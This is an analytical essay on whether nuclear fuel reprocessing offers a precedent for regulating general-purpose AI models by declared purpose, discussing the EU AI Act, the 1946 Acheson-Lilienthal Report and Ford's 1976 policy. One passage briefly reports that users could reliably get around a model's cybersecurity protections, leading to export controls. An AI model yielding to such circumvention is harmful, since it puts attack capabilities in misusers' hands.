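# Nuclear fuel reprocessing and the regulation of general-purpose AI by intended purpose

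## What reprocessing does, and what regulating by intended purpose means

Nuclear fuel reprocessing is the chemical separation of uranium and plutonium from the waste in used reactor fuel. The same kind of separation can supply plutonium for new power station fuel or for a nuclear weapon. A general-purpose AI model is a trained program that can do a wide range of distinct tasks, such as translating a contract, writing software or answering questions about chemistry, and some of those abilities can serve harmful ends as well as useful ones. In both cases, a government must decide whether to control the activity itself, whatever anyone says it is for, or to make the rules depend on the use. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, relies heavily on use, through a concept from product law called the "intended purpose".

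### Reprocessing

Most power reactors run on uranium. A few per cent of the uranium in fresh fuel is uranium-235, which readily splits and releases energy when a neutron strikes it. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly does not split. Some of it absorbs a neutron and turns into plutonium, so a power reactor makes plutonium whether or not its owner wants it. Splitting also leaves fragments called fission products, which build up and absorb neutrons until the fuel is no longer economical to use. Fuel usually spends three to four years in the reactor, according to ASNR's *Les installations du « cycle du combustible nucléaire »* (2026), a chapter of the French nuclear safety regulator's annual report.

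Used nuclear fuel is about 95% uranium, 1% plutonium and 4% fission products, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025). The fission products make the fuel intensely radioactive and hot, so operators first keep it under water to cool. A country can then plan to bury the fuel whole, which is American policy, or reprocess it. A reprocessing plant separates the fuel into uranium, plutonium and a highly radioactive residue, which the operator can set in glass for disposal. Advocates want to use the energy left in the uranium and plutonium and to have less long-lived waste to bury. The Congressional Research Service considers the size of the waste benefit uncertain because it depends largely on technology that nobody has yet developed.

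Used fuel protects the plutonium inside it. The US National Academies cite the fuel's bulk, composition and radiation as obstacles to a thief, or to a government that wanted to divert the material. A tonne of used fuel holds only about ten kilograms of plutonium, spread through material that would give a dangerous dose of radiation to anyone who came close without heavy shielding. Recovering the plutonium requires chemical processing behind that shielding. Separated plutonium lacks this protection because it is compact and concentrated, and workers can store and move it with much lighter equipment. It is very dangerous to inhale, but its radiation penetrates far less than that of the fission products in used fuel. For this reason, the Congressional Research Service rates the plutonium in used fuel as a relatively low proliferation risk (the risk of nuclear weapons spreading) until someone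 separates it.

Reprocessing began as a weapons technology. The United States separated its first kilograms of plutonium during the Second World War for the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the first atomic bombs. Chemists from that project devised PUREX (short for plutonium-uranium extraction) and filed a patent in 1947. Civil separation followed in the 1960s and 1970s. According to *Banning Plutonium Separation* (von Hippel and Takubo, 2022), governments expected uranium to run short and wanted plutonium to start up breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume. Uranium stayed plentiful and breeders never became a commercial product, but several countries kept reprocessing anyway. Every commercial plant still uses the weapons-era PUREX method with some variation, according to the Congressional Research Service, which cites the World Nuclear Association, an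 industry body. French engineers are studying a successor, Pumas, but a 2025 record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, still refers to PUREX as the current process.

The plants at La Hague, on the Normandy coast, reprocess used fuel for civil use at industrial scale. ASNR reports that in 2025 they treated 871 tonnes of used fuel from the electricity company EDF, against a legal limit of 1,700 tonnes a year. Their output included 14 tonnes of plutonium, in the form of oxide, and 1,133 tonnes of uranium. The uranium alone weighed more than the year's whole intake, so some of the output must have come from fuel that entered the process earlier. Ten tonnes of the plutonium went to the Melox factory at Marcoule, which mixes it with uranium oxide to make MOX fuel. Another 10,013 tonnes of used fuel lay in La Hague's pools.

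Orano, which runs both sites, states in its *Annual Activity Report 2025* that MOX supplies 10% of French nuclear electricity, or almost 8% of the country's electricity from all sources. Von Hippel and Takubo, who want a worldwide ban on separating plutonium for any purpose, also put MOX at about a tenth of the fuel in France's conventional reactors. They object to the price of MOX, which they estimate at about ten times that of the uranium fuel it replaces, and to the stockpile of separated civil plutonium. They count more than 300 tonnes worldwide by the end of 2020, roughly twice as much as remained in weapons and weapons programmes.

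The useful product and the dangerous one are therefore the same material, plutonium. The Congressional Research Service notes that separated plutonium could go into fuel for today's reactors, fuel for breeders or warheads, provided that its holder has the expertise and specialised facilities. Reprocessing at La Hague is civil because of what Orano and EDF do with the plutonium afterwards.

### General-purpose AI models

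A trained AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Before training, the weights are close to random and the model produces nonsense. To train it, developers run enormous amounts of text, and often images and sound, through the model and adjust the weights a little at a time so that its predictions improve. Usually the model learns to predict the next fragment of a text, a form of self-supervision that doesn't require anyone to label the examples by hand. Because the text covers law, cookery, biology and computer code, the model becomes useful for all of these to some degree. Further training then shapes how it answers requests. Developers don't have to decide at the outset what the model will be used for.

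The AI Act's definition follows this closely. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can form part of a variety of other products. The definition covers the model's capabilities and the products it can be part of, but not what it is for. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) cites another passage of the Act as a rough measure of generality. Under that passage, a model with at least a billion parameters (weights, in effect), trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general.

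Many products can use the same set of weights because each product needs little else. A software firm that wants to sell a tool for sorting job applications can rent hosted access, which means that its tool sends each application to the computers of the company that made the model and receives an answer. The firm writes standing instructions ("compare this CV with the following job description"), connects a database, designs a screen and puts its own name on the result. A second firm can build a tutoring service this way and a third can build a travel agent's chatbot, all with the same weights. With an open-weight model, a firm can also download the weights, run them on its own machines and train them further for its own purposes.

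Under the Act, a *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. The company that trained the model is therefore a provider, and so is the firm that sells the CV tool, because the tool is itself an AI system. The Act calls the CV firm a "downstream provider" because it has built a model into its system. A developer that trains a model and also sells a chatbot based on it has both roles. This report uses "downstream company" for a firm that builds on somebody else's model. The employer who runs the CV tool is a *deployer*, which the Act defines as a person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The employer and a teenager who asks a chatbot about homework are both users in the ordinary sense, but the teenager is not a deployer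 because the use is personal.

The employer knows exactly what the tool does in the office, and the CV firm knows what it built the tool to do, but the model's developer may know only that a customer is sending a great many documents. Information has to pass down the chain as well as up. Smith and colleagues report that the Act requires the model's provider to give downstream companies the documentation they need to meet their own obligations. That documentation includes a general description of the tasks the provider intends for the model, the kinds of system others can build it into, and the provider's policy on acceptable use. The Act relaxes this duty for some models released under free and open-source licences.

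### Intended purpose

Regulation by intended purpose starts from what the maker of a product says it is for. The AI Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the setting and circumstances of that use. A regulator identifies the purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising and sales statements, and technical documentation. This definition applies to AI systems such as the CV tool, while the Act covers the underlying model through a separate definition based on generality.

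How the law treats an AI system depends largely on the purpose its provider states. The European Commission's public guide to the law, *AI Act*, describes rules on "specific uses of AI" at four levels of risk. Software that sorts CVs for recruitment, scores exams or decides whether someone may have a loan is high-risk. The law bans a few practices, including social scoring. According to the Commission, most other systems carry little or no risk, and a recipe assistant would presumably be one of them even if it ran on the same weights as the CV sorter.

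Other definitions in the Act also depend on intended purpose. A system's "performance" means its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a test of a CV sorter is a test of how well it sorts CVs. A later change that alters the purpose for which the system passed its assessment counts as a "substantial modification". To cover more than the purpose the provider states, the drafters added "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour a provider could reasonably foresee. The marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that amendments in 2026 left all of these definitions unchanged.

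Regulation by intended purpose is much older than AI law, and medical devices are a familiar example. The EU's law on them, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), covers any instrument, software or other article that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. Suppose a firm makes a heart monitor and writes in the manual that doctors should use it to detect irregular rhythms. Because of that statement, the Regulation applies to the monitor, and the firm must show that it is safe and effective for that use before selling it. The statement also limits what the firm may claim in its advertisements.

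A product can do something very similar without being regulated as a medical device. The Dutch company BioSemi sold a system, ActiveTwo, that recorded electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Researchers used it to study cognition, and BioSemi had not designed it for diagnosis or treatment. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the law that preceded the present Regulation, that the rules on devices do not cover a product its maker does not intend for a medical purpose, according to a note by the law firm Covington, *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012). The same principle applies to software. *Digital Health*, a guide by the law firm CMS, quotes the preamble to the present Regulation, under which software for general purposes is not a medical device even when a hospital uses it. For example, a spreadsheet is not a medical device just because a nurse keeps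 blood-pressure readings in it.

The court does not rely only on the manufacturer's statement, though. On 2 July 2026 it ruled on blank plastic wristbands for identifying patients, whose manufacturer had mentioned avoiding medication errors in its advertising. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) sets out the two-part test that the court applied. The manufacturer must describe a medical use, and the product must also be objectively capable of a medical function. The wristbands failed both parts, because the brochure presented them only as a means of identification and a nameplate would have done the same job. Osborne Clarke also warns that a product that meets the definition of a medical device remains covered by the law even if its manufacturer deletes the medical language. Regulating by declared purpose works well here partly because a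 court can compare the brochure with the product. A heart monitor has few uses, its manufacturer knows what they are, and most of them are evident from its design.

A general-purpose model offers no such check, because its design is compatible with nearly any purpose its provider might state. MLex's *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes the concept as typical of product safety legislation and says it "sits oddly" with general-purpose AI systems. Reprocessing seems to be an earlier case of the same problem. A government may sincerely declare that its plant is for electricity, but the plant still produces separated plutonium. That is why American advisers in 1946, and an American president in 1976, sought to restrain the activity itself. Does reprocessing show why general-purpose AI is hard to regulate by declared use, or do the two have little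 in common beyond being able to do both good and harm?

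## The case that the comparison holds

People who think that reprocessing carries a lesson for AI do not need to claim that the two technologies are alike. Their argument concerns the order in which things happen, and it would apply to any technology where they happened in the same order:

1. A single step yields both the useful output and the harmful one.
2. Nobody outside can observe the purpose behind the step, and the purpose can change after the step is complete.
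3. The change can do its harm before anyone detects it and intervenes.
4. Rules must therefore attach to the step itself, whatever purpose its owner declares.

In the nuclear case the step is separating plutonium. Suppose a government opens a reprocessing plant and sincerely declares that it will only make MOX fuel. Fifteen years later a neighbour tests a nuclear weapon and a new government takes office. The stored plutonium is the same, but the old declaration no longer gives any assurance about how it will be used. In AI the step is training a general-purpose model, and a change of purpose can be a much smaller event, such as one customer wanting help to repair a program and the next wanting help to break into it.

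### The reasoning of 1946

The nuclear version dates from early 1946. That January, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the group, which also included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. They worked for seven weeks, visited the wartime sites at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

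*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* opens with an objection to the most popular idea of the time, that countries would promise not to build atomic bombs and international inspectors would check. Peaceful and military development, it argues, are for much of their course "interchangeable and interdependent", so a country that promises to stay peaceful can offer others only "the pledged word and the good faith" of its government. The report considers this too heavy a reliance on good faith, because countries can gain an advantage by developing an atomic bomb in secret and using it by surprise. A government that suspects its neighbour of doing so has a motive to start a secret programme of its own.

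The consultants concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not solve this. Some of their reasons were technical. Where peaceful and military work are nearly identical, an inspector can't tell them apart by looking. Inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they inspected, in a fast-moving science, because they couldn't look for a process they had never heard of. One estimate was that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on individual people as well as accounts and instruments. The consultants doubted that able people would volunteer for such an "immense and dreary task". But they gave more weight to politics. They argued that as long as rival countries could run the dangerous activities themselves, no system of policing, however ingenious, could cope with the rivalry. They still considered inspection vital, provided that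 other measures left the inspectors with less to inspect.

Barnard and colleagues proposed changing what counted as a violation. Under inspection alone, any country may mine uranium, and inspectors must work out what the ore is for. If only an international agency may mine it, a mine opened by anyone else is a violation, and "it is not necessary to wait for evidence" that someone will misuse the ore. They applied the same reasoning to reactors that make plutonium. Anyone other than the agency who built one would break the law "without respect to the use he says he plans to make of it".

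The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority to run all the activities they judged intrinsically dangerous: mining and refining uranium, enriching it, operating reactors that make plutonium, extracting the plutonium in separation plants, and research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical work with radioactive tracers, small research reactors, and power reactors whose fuel the consultants hoped to "denature", or make hard to use in a bomb. An activity counted as safe if, with minimal supervision, it could not contribute to a weapon whatever its operator intended. They also estimated that a country that seized fuel from a permitted power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons, which would give others time to respond.

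The consultants wanted the dangerous activities to continue under the Authority, whose plants they expected to generate about half of all atomic power. Whether a plutonium plant was legal would depend on who owned and ran it rather than on its purpose. That test works only if every country trusts the owner, and no such owner emerged. The United States took a version of the scheme, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, where it failed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites one explanation, that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The failure doesn't undermine the reasoning about purpose, but it shows that the conclusion is much harder to put into practice than to reach.

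### Ford's statement of 1976

Thirty years later President Gerald Ford applied similar reasoning to reprocessing. By then more than thirty countries had or planned nuclear power stations, and the United States no longer had a monopoly on the technology. In his *Statement on Nuclear Policy* (Ford, 1976), issued on 28 October, he said "the root of the problem" was that the same plutonium, once separated from used fuel, can generate more electricity or make nuclear explosives.

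Ford worried that "nations initially having no intention of acquiring nuclear weapons" might later decide that the actions of others had left them no choice. He did not accuse the countries that wanted reprocessing of lying about their plans. His point is stronger than the objection that a government's intentions are hard to know, because even an inspector who could verify that a government was sincere could not be certain what it, or its successor, would want ten years later.

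Ford concluded that reprocessing should not go ahead unless there was sound reason to believe that the world could overcome the risk of proliferation, and that preventing proliferation had to come before economic interests. He deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States, a policy that later presidents revised. He also asked all countries to hold back exports of reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years, and called for an international store for civil plutonium under the IAEA. Countries that did without reprocessing and enrichment plants would receive reliable supplies of reactor fuel in return. Ford wanted more nuclear power, and thought it could grow even if reprocessing proved unacceptable. The restriction was bearable partly because it was narrow enough that a country could give up separating plutonium and keep its nuclear power.

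Neither document shows how often a change of purpose happens before anyone detects it. Later cases give the fear some support. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, after which IAEA inspectors found Iran in breach of its obligations. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme lasted until defectors revealed it. In both cases, though, the government hid the work itself. A rule against the work, whatever its purpose, would have helped only if the work was easier to detect than the intention behind it. The 1946 consultants expected it to be, at least for mines and large plants.

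### The same argument about AI

Claire Boine, a legal scholar, and David Rolnick, a computer scientist, reached a similar position through product law in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (2023), which describes the rise of "models without an intended purpose". The draft Act, then still under negotiation, required the provider of a high-risk system to identify its risks, reduce them through design, and use data suited to the people the system would be used on. They objected that such duties "assume that the purpose comes first, and the system comes second". With a general-purpose model, the system comes first, as it did with GPT-3, a language model with no particular job that OpenAI released in June 2020, ten months before the Commission published its first draft.

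They compare the model's developer with a manufacturer of geotextiles, the synthetic fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain soil. One European standard covers geotextiles for roads and another covers those for dams, and the manufacturer can meet both. A model's developer cannot meet a separate standard for each use, because there are too many uses to prepare for. Each would also call for different data and methods, which would defeat the point of a general-purpose model.

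Developers may not know everything their models can do. Boine and Rolnick point out that GPT-4 could play chess, though badly, without being deliberately trained to. Researchers had also used a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. A provider can therefore state a model's purpose honestly and still cover only a fraction of what the model will do. Boine and Rolnick also cite a drug-discovery model that researchers repurposed to suggest 40,000 possible chemical weapons. That model did have an intended purpose, so the case shows that useful and harmful abilities can have the same basis even in a narrow tool, though not how easily anyone could make the chemicals.

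Evidence from 2026 is more direct. In April the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for this. The ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model much better at both repairing security flaws and exploiting them. A closer AI parallel to plutonium is hard to find, and the account comes from the people who built and tested the model. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* claims more tentatively that the abilities that could speed up vaccine design, such as predicting chemical reactions and guiding laboratory experiments, could also help someone recreate a biological threat, although access to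 laboratories and materials remains a barrier.

Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, observes that the same system can tutor children or assist dangerous criminals. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes civilian and military AI as "identical technologies with different deployment contexts". It says civilian and military uses are easier to separate in nuclear technology, since power stations use low-enriched uranium while weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. That contrast is fair for enrichment but overlooks reprocessing. La Hague separates tonnes of plutonium a year for civil fuel, so the nuclear case is closer to AI than the paper suggests.

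Purpose is also hard to observe in AI. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that training establishes a model's capabilities, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that they are "not visible from any single application". For example, the model behind a recruitment firm's CV sorter may also be able to find security flaws, but nothing in the firm's paperwork would reveal this to a regulator. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no leading AI developer of their own. Prohibitions there covered what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". It is reasonable to infer from the wording of these rules that enforcement will come too late, but the study counted only how the rules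 are worded and did not measure when enforcement happens.

A company that offers hosted access can at least watch for harmful requests, an advantage that a nuclear inspector lacks. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, said that even one failure in 100,000 would be too many for biological weapons and that the company needed something like "near perfection". There may be little time to correct a miss. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview can turn a newly disclosed software flaw into a working attack in hours instead of weeks. This finding concerns the speed of an attack, not how long a customer's change of purpose would go unnoticed. Still, the margin here is less than a day, compared with the two or three years that satisfied the consultants of 1946.

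The United States has since acted much as the argument recommends. Lawfare reports that in 2026 it applied export controls to an AI model for the first time, having previously controlled the chips used to train models. Geopolitical Monitor identifies the model as Anthropic's Fable and links the order to reports that users could reliably get around the model's cybersecurity protections. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the affected models from everyone, including people who used them for harmless tasks such as spreadsheet work.

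### What the argument depends on

The argument requires only that AI and reprocessing share the sequence of step, purpose and change. Software does not have to resemble plutonium, which must come out of a reactor and through a separation plant, whereas anyone can copy a model's weights at almost no cost. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) locates the likeness "in terms of consequences rather than physics". Whether the argument is sound depends on whether its premises are true of AI, and nuclear history does not affect that.

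The analogy can therefore illustrate the reason for controlling the step, but it is not itself a reason. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the comparison gives writers useful concepts, warnings about failed policies, and precedents for ambitious proposals. These benefits do not depend on a close likeness between the technologies, so they are not evidence that an AI model has the properties that made separated plutonium so hard to control.

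The argument also rests on a premise that is easy to miss in the nuclear case, which is that the harm must be too great to leave to punishment afterwards. Kitchen knives show why the premise is needed. The same manufacturing process yields cooking tools and weapons, the manufacturer can't know what a buyer intends, and a buyer can change his mind faster than any police force could react. Yet governments let people buy kitchen knives and punish those who stab someone, because the harm from each crime, however terrible, is limited. The consultants of 1946 were dealing with a weapon against which they saw no adequate military defence, and Ford warned that "Our answers cannot be partially successful." Few would dispute that nuclear weapons are too dangerous to leave to punishment afterwards. In AI, the same could be true of a model that gave real help with a biological weapon, but it is not true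 of a biased CV sorter, whose victims can go to court. At most, then, the argument supports control over models with severely dangerous abilities, not over every general-purpose model.

The weakness of declared purpose leaves open what the rules should target instead. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) also starts from the observation that general-purpose systems lack a shared purpose, and concludes that regulators should look at particular uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), would regulate the large developers as companies, because rules for models and rules for uses may both miss the most distinctive risks.

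Each part of the argument can be tested against facts. If developers can remove a harmful ability from a model and leave the useful ones intact, then training need not produce both. The EU's experience with the AI Act, which sorts systems by declared purpose, can test the claim that regulators learn too little from such declarations. Whether change will happen too fast to detect, and whether a rule could control training at all, depends on whether AI has anything that inspectors can count and governments can withhold, as they can with plutonium. The conclusion also needs to be checked against nuclear practice. If the governments that control reprocessing do ask who wants the plutonium and why, the nuclear precedent gives much less support to rules that ignore purpose.

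## The case that the comparison fails

Someone can reject the nuclear comparison and still think AI is hard to sort by purpose. In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) write that "no narrow capability" separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones. A system that drafts a firm's mass emails, for example, could just as easily draft disinformation. They agree with Boine and Rolnick on this point but disagree about nuclear technology, where they see "hard lines" between civil and military work that made it much easier to stop weapons from spreading. If they are right, nuclear history offers no precedent for governing a technology that is hard to sort by purpose, and the argument for controlling AI models whatever their declared purpose has to be made without that precedent.

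### How hard the lines were

A country can run power reactors on uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb, without reprocessing the used fuel. It never has to enrich uranium to bomb grade or separate plutonium. Klyman and Piliero call these two processes unique to bomb-making and say they "have no peaceful purpose". They describe American nuclear trade as based on this division. Under arrangements with nearly 50 countries, the partners receive fuel for light-water reactors, the ordinary kind, and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. If the division were that clear, an inspector who found a plutonium separation plant would not need to ask what it was for.

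The claim that reprocessing has "no peaceful purpose" is wrong. The plutonium from La Hague is for power station fuel, and France no longer makes any for its nuclear weapons. The French government has decided to continue reprocessing as part of its new nuclear programme, according to ASNR. Orano plans a new reprocessing plant and a new MOX factory. They are meant to operate until 2125, serving today's reactors and later the next generation, according to World Nuclear News' *French ministerial council reiterates need for nuclear revival*. The civil rationale is that recycling yields some 25–30% more energy from the original uranium, by the industry's own figure in the World Nuclear Association's *Processing of Used Nuclear Fuel*. Even highly enriched uranium is used as civilian reactor fuel, in more than a hundred places by the count of the panel that published von Hippel and Takubo.

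The United States also does not set the same limits on reprocessing for every partner. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, has the right to reprocess, and von Hippel and Takubo report that South Korea has pressed the United States for the same right.

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), tested the idea of a line between civilian and military use across 24 kinds of armament. For each, they assessed how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. They judged the first by whether the civilian and military versions look alike, follow the same path of development and appear in the same settings, and by how fast one converts into the other. Nuclear technology did badly on all four measures. A 1963 American intelligence estimate had already described the plutonium route to a weapon as, in its earlier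 stages, "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program".

On this account, control was possible because nuclear technology is a niche. Nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the army and the economy, so a foreign inspector inside one learns little about anything else. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to spy on the nuclear industry's trade secrets, but they mentioned no wider danger. Governments could therefore accept the intrusive inspections required for a technology whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart.

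When a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to see more than governments can safely show them. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". They place five cases in it, including cyber weapons, recent drones and space technology since 1970. Only one produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no provisions for verification. The problem came up in the late 1970s during talks on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans replied that the Shuttle was harmless, but struggled to find a way to let the Soviets verify this.

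Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to land in the dead zone too. If it does, Klyman and Piliero are right that AI will be harder to control than nuclear technology, but their reason is wrong. Civilian and military reprocessing were also hard to tell apart, but reprocessing was far less entangled with other activities. Vaynman and Volpe did not include AI among the cases they coded, so this is a forecast from their theory. The theory is also about treaties between rivals, where inspections can reveal military secrets to an adversary. A government that inspects a company on its own territory does not create that risk, so we can infer little from the dead zone about domestic law such as the AI Act.

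### Generality, inputs and thresholds

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn, who write on military technology, describe three differences between nuclear technology and AI, one of which is generality. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most geopolitically significant use of nuclear technology has been in weapons. AI has uses in almost every trade, most of them commercial. Horowitz and Kahn take seriously the fear that AI could teach unskilled people to make weapons of mass destruction, though in June 2025 they were uncertain whether the risk was real or hypothetical. They add that training more physicists also brings a country closer to such weapons, yet nobody regulates doctorates as arms. The comparison with training physicists is weaker than it looks, because a doctorate takes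 years and equips one person, while a single model can serve millions of people at once.

They also argue that AI's inputs are harder to control. Governments can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium, but advanced chips, the nearest equivalent in AI, are already being smuggled and may matter less as methods improve. Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, and a cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. This objection concerns the feasibility of control, so someone could accept it in full and still put very little trust in a provider's statement of what its model is for.

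Finally, Horowitz and Kahn argue that nuclear weapons and AI benefit a country in different ways. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, which is why Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Non-proliferation efforts can therefore focus on one threshold, a state's first bomb. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, because its value rises with its quality, and a government that denies a rival the best models leaves it with slightly worse ones. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might be an exception and give whoever built it first a lasting advantage, but they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven.

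This seems right about rivalry between states but much less so about misuse. Someone who wants to black out a city needs a model capable enough to help, and gains little from a more capable one. Misuse of this kind therefore has a capability threshold, and a policy could try to keep people from crossing it.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that the defence would not hold for long. She accepts that AI may soon make catastrophic attacks much easier and that society is not ready for them, but objects that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling once someone has reached it. She asks the reader to imagine that nuclear technology had developed this way, with each advance reducing the uranium a weapon needs. Tracking large stocks and enrichment plants would be enough at first. Eventually the authorities would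 have to watch anybody with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, and the controls would become more invasive and less effective. She estimates that AI work that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later.

Toner still favours a lag of months or years between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. During this "adaptation buffer", as she calls it, power companies can repair their defences and health authorities can stockpile protective equipment. The buffer amounts to a temporary control on the activity, whatever use anyone declares. It partly resembles the three-year pause on exports that Ford asked for in 1976, but Ford hoped to use the time to agree on lasting restraint, while Toner would use it to prepare for the restraint to end.

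### What it costs to do without

Reprocessing does have a peaceful purpose, contrary to what the critics claim, but correcting this mistake makes their case stronger. A country can forbid reprocessing and keep nearly all the benefits of nuclear power, but it could not forbid general-purpose AI models without losing nearly all the benefits of general-purpose AI.

The nuclear half of this claim is well supported. By 2022 only China, France, India, Japan and Russia were still committed to reprocessing. Von Hippel writes in *The Costs and Benefits of Reprocessing* that most countries have decided recycling plutonium is not worth the high cost. In the United States, President Carter froze the licensing of a commercial plant in 1977. President Reagan lifted the freeze but refused to subsidise the industry, and the electricity companies, with nobody to sell plutonium to, backed burying the fuel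 instead. In Britain, the government required the newly privatised power companies to send fuel to a large plant at Sellafield. EDF later bought the companies' reactors and did not renew the contracts, and the plant closed in 2018. Von Hippel and Takubo infer that reprocessing continues only where governments insist on it. They also cite an official estimate that known uranium resources would last more than 135 years at the 2019 rate of use.

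Von Hippel and Takubo are campaigning for a ban, and theirs is not the only estimate of the costs. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, reviewed several cost comparisons and found that the results depended heavily on the economic assumptions. France would also face practical problems if it stopped reprocessing, because its storage pools are already filling up. But the National Academies, which are not campaigning for a ban, describe much the same history. In many places, alternatives to using fuel once and storing it have stalled for decades, partly because of cost, while the power stations kept running.

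There is a legal precedent for disregarding a peaceful purpose that everyone admits is real. In the 1960s, American and Soviet weapons laboratories promoted nuclear explosions as a cheap way to dig harbours and canals or free natural gas from rock, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 allowed for them. By the 1990s, governments had concluded that the contamination outweighed the benefits. The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty therefore prohibited weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion". Von Hippel and Takubo likewise want to ban separating plutonium "for any purpose". In both cases, purpose is disregarded partly because the legitimate purpose has so little value.

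Whether a technology is dispensable, though, is easier to judge in hindsight. While governments still expected a uranium shortage, reprocessing looked like the future of the nuclear industry, and Ford's policy turned out to sacrifice little because the shortage never came. Calling a particular kind of AI model indispensable today is also a forecast.

The contrast with AI is still large, because a ban on one set of weights would remove the translator, the tutoring service and the CV sorter together. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI is not a "self-contained pure weapon" and is closer to industrialisation. He notes that although some factories could make chemical weapons, free societies did not give governments control of every factory. His argument answers the comparison with a bomb, which he says does one thing. It answers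 the comparison with reprocessing less completely, because separated plutonium can be used for both fuel and weapons.

Encryption may be a better parallel for the critics. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, discuss it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The American government reasonably feared that encryption would hide criminals from the police. It imposed export controls, proposed that every product give the authorities access, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan's broader objection is that such restrictions burden toolmakers and the public in order to stop a few bad actors. Had the government succeeded,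 the United States would have given up far more than France would by closing La Hague.

All this is a strong argument against forbidding general-purpose models, but hardly anyone proposes that. If controls cover only models with severely dangerous abilities, the loss is whatever those models offer beyond the ones people can already use. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that open-weight models a little behind the best may be good enough for most business work, and for most illicit work as well, and conclude that control would achieve little. They don't add that, if they are right, control would also do little harm, because a firm denied the newest model could carry on with last year's. A restriction is worth having only where the new model adds a serious danger that older models lack, and that danger outweighs the added benefit to everyone else. Such cases might be rare, given that Mythos Preview's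 skills at attack and repair improved together.

### Learning from a poor likeness

Hatz doubts that such differences, however real, make the comparison useless. For her 2025 review, she searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that uses nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. She selected 43 works and sorted them by the problem they address.

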